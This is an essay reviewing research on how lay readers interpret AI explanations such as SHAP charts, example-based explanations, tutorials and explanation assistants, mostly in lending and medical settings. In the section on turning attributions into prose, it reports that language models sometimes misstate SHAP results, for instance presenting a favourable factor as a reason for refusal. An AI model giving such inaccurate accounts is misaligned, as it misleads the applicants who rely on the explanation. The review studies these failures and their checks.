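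Familiar charts may work as well as text if they come with a few definitions. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) asked 15 people to explore a screen showing an invented patient's diabetes risk. Participants generally found ordinary bar charts easy but struggled with a less familiar chart of the factors behind the risk. Some didn't know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes, or whether the risk covered ten years or a lifetime, both of which one sentence could have explained.

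The researchers compared nine of these people's self-ratings with the scores given to their interview answers. Six had understood the main screen better than they thought. The sample was small and most participants had a scientific or technical background, but the result suggests that people can underrate their understanding too.

### Similar past cases

Some explanations avoid numbers by showing past cases that resemble the new one. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script chosen to be unfamiliar to participants. The 98 participants saw 36 images, half of which a neural network had misread. Each image came with the network's answer and three examples from the network's training data, and participants judged whether the answer was right.

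For one group, software chose examples the standard way, by their similarity to the new image. This can hide a mistake. If the network labels a 4 as a 5, the most similar 5s are likely to be oddly written ones, which make the answer look reasonable. For the other group, it chose typical examples of the digit the network had chosen, so that people could more easily see that the new image didn't belong with them.

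People who saw typical examples judged the network correctly 70 per cent of the time and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65 per cent and 15.7 seconds for the other group. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the improvement.

Every participant saw examples of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether examples are better than no explanation. Digits are also easier to compare than people. A refused loan applicant who saw three typical refused applicants might notice that they had lower incomes and more missed payments than she did, but she couldn't tell which of these differences affected the model's decision.

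### Turning an attribution into prose

Rago and colleagues didn't test a text version of SHAP because they couldn't see how to write one that was both faithful and easy to follow. Developers can now get such text from a language model. They give it a table of the features, the applicant's values and their SHAP values, along with the prediction and some instructions, and it writes a short account of the decision.

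The account can contain errors that weren't in the table. For the applicant who earns $60,000 and has missed two payments, income raised her score, but the missed payments lowered it by more. A language model might write that the bank refused her because her income is modest and she has missed two payments. This sounds sensible, but it puts the smaller factor first and wrongly gives her income as a reason for refusal.

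| Feature | In the prose | In the SHAP results |
|---|---|---|
| Income | First, lowered her score, $60,000 | Second, raised her score, $60,000 |
| Missed payments | Second, lowered her score, 2 | First, lowered her score, 2 |

Software can find such errors by making the same comparison. In the system described in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished prose. The system compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches. Another language model then looks up the correct entries and writes feedback for a revision.

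This works only if the first step extracts the facts correctly. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested an extraction model on narratives that a language model had written from deliberately shuffled SHAP values, and the extraction model flagged all of them. It also flagged eight of another 60 narratives, and only one of those eight narratives was correct.

Asking a language model to rate an explanation's faithfulness seems less reliable. *XAI-Arena* (2026) compared such ratings with a technical test, which removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. The correlation was only −0.127, where 0 would mean no relationship. The ratings correlated much more closely with the explanations' stability, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

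*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined the errors several language models made when writing about SHAP results. Each model copied at least 90 per cent of the values correctly on every dataset. Most ranking errors put the correct top three features in the wrong order. Errors in direction were more worrying, because 86 per cent of them presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

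The study identifies two causes of false explanations. One is that a language model can go by how a feature sounds instead of its SHAP value. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history both sound bad, but the SHAP values showed that they counted in applicants' favour. The other cause is that language models sometimes misstate the facts to justify a refusal. Some groups are more likely to have the feature values that trigger these errors, so they are more likely to receive a false explanation.

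*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models that made financial predictions themselves. Their descriptions of a feature's effect could contradict the SHAP values for their predictions, apparently because the descriptions were based on associations with the feature's name. Applicants probably share many of these associations, so they would find the errors hard to notice.

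Even when every rank, direction and value in the prose is correct, readers may mistake it for advice on what to change, as some did with Alex's SHAP chart. The automatic check covers only those three things, so it would miss an invented reason why the bank worries about missed payments.

### Generated text beside a chart

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested how people respond to such text when shown beside the original chart. The experiment covered seven settings, from credit risk to faulty circuit boards, with charts that included SHAP plots and heat maps. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from an image of each chart and some facts about the model behind it. It was instructed to cover six things, including how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and what that meant in practice. All 128 participants saw every chart both with and without the text.

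With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often.

Both figures are self-ratings. The researchers found that the rise in trust closely followed the rise in perceived understanding, but they acknowledge that an illusion of understanding could explain this.

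The content of the text may also have increased trust directly. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about a heat map of a circuit board ended by reporting that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which could reassure someone who hadn't understood the map. The text also included a useful warning that the map showed where the model had detected a fault, but not why the fault had occurred or what type it was. The researchers could have learned more by asking whether people had understood this warning.

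### Asking the model questions

A fixed explanation can't cover everything a reader wants to know. TalkToModel, a system from 2023, let people ask questions about a model in ordinary language, and many later assistants follow the same pattern. The software translates a question into an operation on the model, carries it out and reports the result. If the applicant on $40,000 asked how she would fare on $58,000, the software wouldn't have to guess, because it could rerun the bank's formula with the new income and report a 50 per cent chance of approval.

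According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, conversational systems of this kind have improved people's performance on tasks, but they assume that people know what to ask. Someone who has misread a chart may see no reason to ask about it. The interviews with nine lay readers showed that an assistant can also answer a question correctly without correcting the misreading that prompted it.

### An assistant that explains what a chart can't show

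Xuan and colleagues designed Explanation Navigator to correct such misreadings. They drew on research into misconceptions, which suggests that people are more likely to give up a false belief if they learn both why it is wrong and what is true instead. Suppose someone looking at a set of ICE curves asks which feature mattered most. The assistant then takes four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know, which here is how the features rank.
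2. It checks whether the current explanation can answer the question, using notes that the researchers wrote about each explanation's purpose, method and limits.
3. If the explanation can't answer it, the assistant tells the person why. Here, it would say that ICE curves don't measure how much each feature contributed to the current score.
4. It presents an explanation that can answer the question, in this case a feature attribution, and explains why this one is suitable.

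A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary software calculates the values and draws the charts.

In the online experiment, 316 people studied either feature attributions or ICE curves for two applicants. Most participants knew little about AI. For each type of explanation, one group received only a short note about what it showed. A second group also had an assistant that stopped after the third step, and a third group had the full assistant. People with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

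Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the assistant, using only what they had learned. Six of the questions were out of scope, so the correct answer to those was "cannot tell".

| Correct answers | No assistant | Limits explained | Limits explained and second explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature attribution, out-of-scope questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
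| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, out-of-scope questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Every increase from one column to the next is statistically significant. The full version of the assistant also improved people's answers to questions that the explanation could answer, from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent for feature attributions and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves. More than three-quarters of the questions they asked the assistant were out of scope, which might have taught them to choose "cannot tell" indiscriminately, but then they would have done worse on the answerable questions.

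Two of the overall figures for feature attributions don't match the separate scores. With no assistant, four questions at 67.6 per cent and six at 28.7 per cent would give 44.3 per cent overall, not the reported 49.3. The same calculation for the full version gives 71.6 per cent, not the reported 76.0. The total gain is about 27 points either way, but the second explanation would account for about 10 of them instead of 14.5.

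The experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts, because people took the test immediately after using the assistant. Those with an assistant also spent longer on the study, averaging 15.7 minutes with the shorter version and 16.2 with the full one, compared with 10.1 minutes without an assistant. Extra time with the charts may explain part of their advantage, but it can't explain much of the difference between the two versions, which took almost equally long.

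The experiment shows that explaining the limits of the current explanation helps, and that adding a second, suitable explanation helps more. No group had an assistant that gave the second explanation without first discussing those limits, so we don't know whether it would have been enough by itself. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because it hadn't reliably corrected misreadings in the interviews, but those involved only nine people.

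The assistant was also well prepared for this test, because the researchers' notes included misreadings from the interviews and the test asked about the same kinds of information. It might do less well with a misunderstanding nobody had foreseen. Even with the full version, people failed to recognise more than a third of the out-of-scope questions.

### When explanations persuade more than they inform

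Conversation can also make people too willing to follow an AI system. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. Some had a dashboard of explanations, while others could ask a conversational assistant for explanations such as SHAP values and counterfactuals.

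The assistant improved understanding and trust only to a limited extent compared with the dashboard. People using either one relied too heavily on the AI, and more so when language models powered the conversation. He and colleagues suggest that both formats gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which led them to overestimate the AI.

This doesn't contradict the results for Explanation Navigator, because the experiments measured different things. Xuan and colleagues tested whether people knew what an explanation could show, but didn't ask them to accept or reject the AI's advice. The assistant built by He and colleagues matched questions with explanations, but lacked the step that points out what the current explanation can't show. Nobody has yet tested whether that step would also make people more careful about following wrong advice.

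People can trust an explanation more without understanding it better. In the cancer experiments, members of the public trusted the text more than the SHAP charts, although they did no better than chance at recognising what either set of percentages meant.

False explanations can do harm even when the AI's advice is right. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites research in which people picked up faulty reasoning from incorrect explanations and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. Language models' errors about whether a factor helped or hurt an applicant could have the same effect. An applicant wrongly told that her income counted against her may still believe it when she applies to another bank.

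A company that relied on customer ratings could easily choose the wrong design. In the experiment with 316 people, one group had an assistant that explained only the limits of a feature attribution. They rated the attribution as less detailed than people without an assistant did, but scored 12 points higher on the test. The full assistant raised scores by 27 points for feature attributions and 32 for ICE curves, but people didn't rate either explanation as significantly easier to understand.

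## What expertise and training do for the reader

An organisation can teach people to read the explanations it already has, instead of changing them or the model. But several studies suggest that people who already have the relevant knowledge often don't read explanations well, which makes this approach less promising.

### Experienced data scientists and SHAP charts

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Each person explored data about Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who survived, using SHAP charts and a tutorial on how to read them. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

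| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.95 | 6.1 |
| Share of the session spent on the tutorial | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Share of the session spent on the SHAP charts | 31.6% | 32.1% |

Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did better because they studied every chart closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and remembered details that helped them with the questions. The experts typically examined one chart, skimmed similar ones and relied more on ideas they had formed from the data.

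However, the gap is only two-thirds of a question. Scores varied so much within each group that two equally skilled groups of this size would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The study therefore gives no sign that experience helps people read SHAP charts, but it doesn't show that experience hurts either. The novices also weren't lay readers, since 21 of the 23 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

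Both experts and novices made mistakes that a lay reader might make. One expert wasn't sure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, which it isn't. Several experts blamed SHAP for odd patterns that came from the data or the model, and only two traced them to the right source. One novice misremembered a chart as showing that men had been more likely to survive than women, and then thought that an individual prediction confirmed it. In fact, a far higher proportion of the women survived.

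The questions may have favoured people who study charts closely over people who are good at finding faults in a model. But experience doesn't guarantee being good at finding faults either. The 11 data scientists in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the planted faults despite having a tutorial.

Naqvi and colleagues also found it hard to identify experts. In their first round of recruitment, 400 people scored well on a test of AI knowledge. When the researchers interviewed some of them, most knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Almost everyone also rated their own knowledge highly. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and people they trusted. Other online studies that sort participants by a quiz or a self-rating could have the same problem without the researchers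 noticing.

A smaller comparison, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), gave ten novices and ten experts software for building and explaining models without programming. Novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably, though the difference was not statistically significant, and experts wanted more detail. Eighty per cent of the participants completed a task that involved producing and interpreting a SHAP chart, but that figure combines both groups, so it doesn't show which group read the charts more accurately.

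### Why an AI background can increase trust in numbers

Training can also make a format seem trustworthy to people who can't interpret it. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) studied 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary sentences, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of numbers.

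The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how good each possible action would be. The robot chooses the action with the highest Q-value. The students had already taken exams on this technique, but the researchers didn't tell anyone what the numbers were or which action each number belonged to, so nobody could have used them to work out why the robot had moved.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, but they had about as much confidence in the numerical robot as in the one that announced its moves, and they thought the numerical robot was more intelligent. People without an AI background had less confidence in the numerical robot but didn't consider it significantly less intelligent. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the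 other group.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same research, attributes these reactions to different mental shortcuts. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand the numbers. Some people without that background assumed a robot must be clever if they couldn't understand its numbers. The paper warns that a company could exploit both reactions by displaying manipulated numbers to win people's trust.

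The experiment measured impressions rather than comprehension, and students partway through a degree may be more impressed by numbers than people who have worked with them for years. Still, the result is a reason for caution about short courses that teach what SHAP is for but not how to recognise when a chart is missing its scale or reference.

### Knowledge of the subject

People who know the subject can notice when an answer is wrong, even if they don't understand the explanation method. Ford and Keane (2022) tested this in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* by giving 96 English speakers the same task with familiar and unfamiliar material. Participants saw handwritten digits that a neural network had classified, half of them Arabic numerals and half in Kannada script. Each image came with the network's answer and three similar examples. Participants, who had also seen the standard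 form of every digit, rated how strongly they agreed that the network was right.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a correct answer | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Recognised a wrong answer | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the examples when the network was right, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of the examples when the network was wrong, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The first two rows leave out people who chose the middle of the scale. Of the remaining participants, those shown Kannada digits accepted more than half of the network's mistakes. They did not know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one, which people learn over years of reading a script. They also rated the examples as fairly helpful even when they missed the mistakes.

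Ford and Keane conclude that the examples didn't help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group that saw no examples. It does show that the same people, given the same kind of explanation, were much better at catching mistakes in a subject they knew. Ford and Keane's later experiment with Kannada digits suggests that better-chosen examples can make up for a little of the missing knowledge.

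Teaching readers about the subject of the decision may also help. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which people without expertise made lending decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who also read why each factor matters to such a decision made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less. For the loan applicant, the equivalent would be a note on why lenders care about missed payments. It could help her judge whether a reason makes sense, but it wouldn't help her interpret a SHAP value of −0.45.

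By contrast, the meteorology data expert in *XALIGN* knew the subject but found it harder than the other participants to connect the attributions with the model's rules. The tool shows the attributions as a coloured grid and adds squares, which are larger for features used in more rules.

To link the colours and squares correctly, a reader has to know how a random forest produces rules, which years of experience with weather models wouldn't teach. A tree can use a feature near the top, where it affects many cases, or deep in a branch, where it affects very few. Both uses add to the count, so a large square doesn't imply a large effect. In the weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event had large squares but mostly pale colours, because the model used it often but it didn't push predictions strongly in any direction.

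Only three people took part. All of them had a walkthrough of the tool first, and all agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction. But only one agreed that they understood why the model had made it. The other two were unsure, including at least one with the technical background.

General skill with numbers may matter as well. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) had people try software that builds models automatically, and tested their numeracy and their tendency to check a first answer. A typical question asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10.

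People who did better on these tests said the software's output made more sense to them. Expertise in the subject made no detectable difference. People familiar with machine learning felt more able to discover new patterns, but Gleaves and colleagues caution that this didn't necessarily lead to meaningful insights. These are self-ratings from 38 of the 86 people recruited, and those who finished may have been unusually keen. If the result is right, medical training doesn't ensure that a doctor can interpret a model's output, and a bank can't assume that a customer with a degree can.

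### Tutorials and worked examples

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) reports one of the larger experiments on teaching people what a model has learned. The model, a linear formula that gives each word a weight, identified fake hotel reviews with 86 per cent accuracy. The genuine reviews came from a travel website, and paid writers made up the fake ones. People are usually poor at telling the two apart, so the researchers tested whether a short tutorial could teach them what the model had learned.

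The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to six groups of 80. One group read guidelines, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more concrete details about the room. Three groups each worked through ten reviews, which were chosen differently for each group. Participants in these groups guessed whether each review was genuine, then saw the right answer and the model's answer, with the ten most important words marked in green for genuine or red for fake. A fifth group had both the guidelines and the examples, and a sixth had no training. The session was meant to take no more than half an hour.

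Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. People who had taken a tutorial were right about 60 per cent of the time. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the written guidelines and for examples chosen at random. No tutorial was significantly better than another, and carefully selected examples had no advantage over random ones.

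People's opinions of the tutorials were again a poor guide to how much the tutorials helped. About 90 per cent of those who had both guidelines and examples found the tutorial useful, the highest figure for any group, yet their improvement over the untrained group wasn't statistically significant.

Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why the examples taught so little. Many memorised words, and one recited that "Chicago" was deceptive. The word can signal deception because someone who imagines a stay tends to name the city, while a real guest mentions particular places. The tutorial marked the word but didn't give this reason. All 12 students who saw examples were confused about why the words mattered, and they made up reasons to help them remember.

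In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most then had help while they judged the new reviews. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent when important words were marked in red and green to show whether they pointed to a genuine or a fake review. Marking the words in a single colour brought no significant improvement. Lai and colleagues note that people in an earlier study did about as well with similar help and hardly any training. The tutorial may have helped mainly by letting people reach that level without seeing the model's own answer.

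A third experiment compared the linear formula with BERT, a neural network that was right 91 per cent of the time. BERT was more accurate, but tutorials and explanations based on the formula helped people more. This is a point in favour of white-box models, and it showed up because people had to apply what they had learned to a real problem. Testing whether they could predict one model's output would have missed it.

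The gains carried over to reviews people hadn't seen, but the researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted. People were also asked to detect fake reviews, not to say what an explanation can and can't show, so someone who learned to distrust the word "Chicago" could still misread a SHAP chart.

Practice with charts may work better. The novices in the Titanic study misread the denser SHAP charts at first, but became noticeably more accurate during a session of just over an hour in which they had to think aloud. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear whether the tutorial, the practice or having to explain their reasoning caused the improvement.

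Training in one method can also raise trust in it without making it the most useful one. In a study of cancer diagnosis, Nneke, Crockett and Latham (2024), in *Remember Non-Specialists?*, gave people without technical training one session on SHAP. The participants trusted SHAP more than explanations based on similar cases, yet 81 per cent found the similar cases more useful. A hospital that offered patients training in SHAP and then asked which explanation they trusted could wrongly conclude that SHAP was the most useful to them.

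### General lessons about AI

Courses in AI literacy teach how AI systems work and where they fail, and don't usually focus on one kind of chart. Researchers often judge these courses by whether people rely on AI sensibly afterwards. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites as evidence that AI literacy is one factor in how much people trust and rely on AI. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes a more active lesson, in which people look for faults in an AI system to learn when to follow its advice.

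Relying on a model is different from understanding it. Someone who has learned that AI makes mistakes may reject its advice more often without knowing which advice is wrong. In the hotel experiment, anyone who copied all the model's answers would have scored about 86 per cent, far more than people scored on their own, so a lesson that only made them warier would have lowered their scores.

Lessons on using chatbots have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reported that a literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But the paper cites earlier work, co-written by Aru, in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Learning to question a chatbot in general seems easier than learning to recognise a particular wrong answer. Ford and Keane's experiment showed that recognising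 wrong answers also takes knowledge of the subject.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such skills last. Over four weeks, people judged claims with and without a persuasive chatbot. They were much more accurate with its help, but their unaided accuracy, measured after each conversation, declined steadily. Tiredness may explain part of the decline, and a chatbot that argues for a conclusion differs from one that teaches a method. Even so, anyone who offers an assistant for training should test people without it some weeks later.

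### Correcting a particular mistake

Readers of explanations tend to make the same few mistakes, so a short text could name one, say why it is wrong and give the correct reading. Education researchers call this a refutation text. For the loan applicant's SHAP chart, it might read:

*"You may think that the minus sign beside your income shows which way to change it. It doesn't. It means that your income lowered your score compared with the average applicant's. To find out what a raise would do, look at the chart of your score at different incomes."*

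This takes seconds to read and requires no knowledge of game theory. Indirect evidence suggests that it would help. Tešić and Hahn found that a reminder about correlation and causation weakened people's tendency to treat counterfactuals as advice about the world. Naqvi and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations that anticipated people's misconceptions improved their decision-making skills. The assistant built by Xuan and colleagues applied the same principle in conversation, and its users made large gains on an immediate test.

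Unlike an assistant, a printed text can't respond to a particular reader's misunderstanding, so its effect would probably be smaller. It could also backfire by introducing a mistake to readers who hadn't made it. An experiment could test both points by giving one group the ordinary chart and another the chart with three such sentences, then asking everyone the same questions about a new applicant a month later.

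### Who should have to learn

Even effective training would raise the question of who should have to take it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes patients, loan applicants and job seekers as especially vulnerable, because explanations can easily mislead them and they don't know enough to check the system. They didn't choose the model and can't repair it. If a loan applicant has to study log-odds before she can contest a refusal, the bank has shifted onto her some of the work created by its decision to use a complicated model. A tutorial could also let the bank blame any misunderstanding on customers who hadn't finished it.

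The usual reply is that people already train to use difficult instruments. Reading a brain scan takes training, for example, but hospitals still use scanners. *XALIGN* compares its tool with other expert tools that become easier with use, and two of its three participants expected to get more out of the tool with more time. Ford and Keane cite research in which trainee pathologists became steadily more efficient at examining images during their residencies.

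This reply is right for professionals, but it depends on much more training than most organisations offer. A residency takes years, and senior colleagues correct the trainee's mistakes, whereas the tutorials in these experiments took minutes. Scans and blood tests also have established conventions, while a SHAP value of −0.5 can mean different things at two banks that use different scales or reference groups, so someone who has learned to read one bank's charts may misread the other's. Shared conventions would make training more useful, because people could still apply it after changing employers.

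The case for training doesn't extend to the people whom decisions affect. A loan officer may see explanations every day, while an applicant may see one in several years and have no chance to practise. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and each needs ten minutes of instruction. That would take almost 1,700 hours of their time, while an eight-hour day of training for 50 loan officers would take 400. The officers could also keep using what they learned.

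How well this division of labour works depends on whose interests the trained person represents. A doctor who understands a model's output can use it on her patient's behalf, but a loan officer works for the bank that refused the applicant. An independent debt adviser or consumer organisation would be a better interpreter for the applicant, so they need the training too, and enough information from the bank to use it.

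Some public education is still worthwhile. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends engaging, accessible lessons that build on what people already know, and mentions games for younger users. It also suggests that developers replace technical scores with simple summaries, since everyday users can't be expected to know what 85 per cent on a benchmark means. Such lessons can teach people to ask what an explanation leaves out, but they can't teach everyone the conventions of every lender's charts, so lenders that rely on those charts should explain them.
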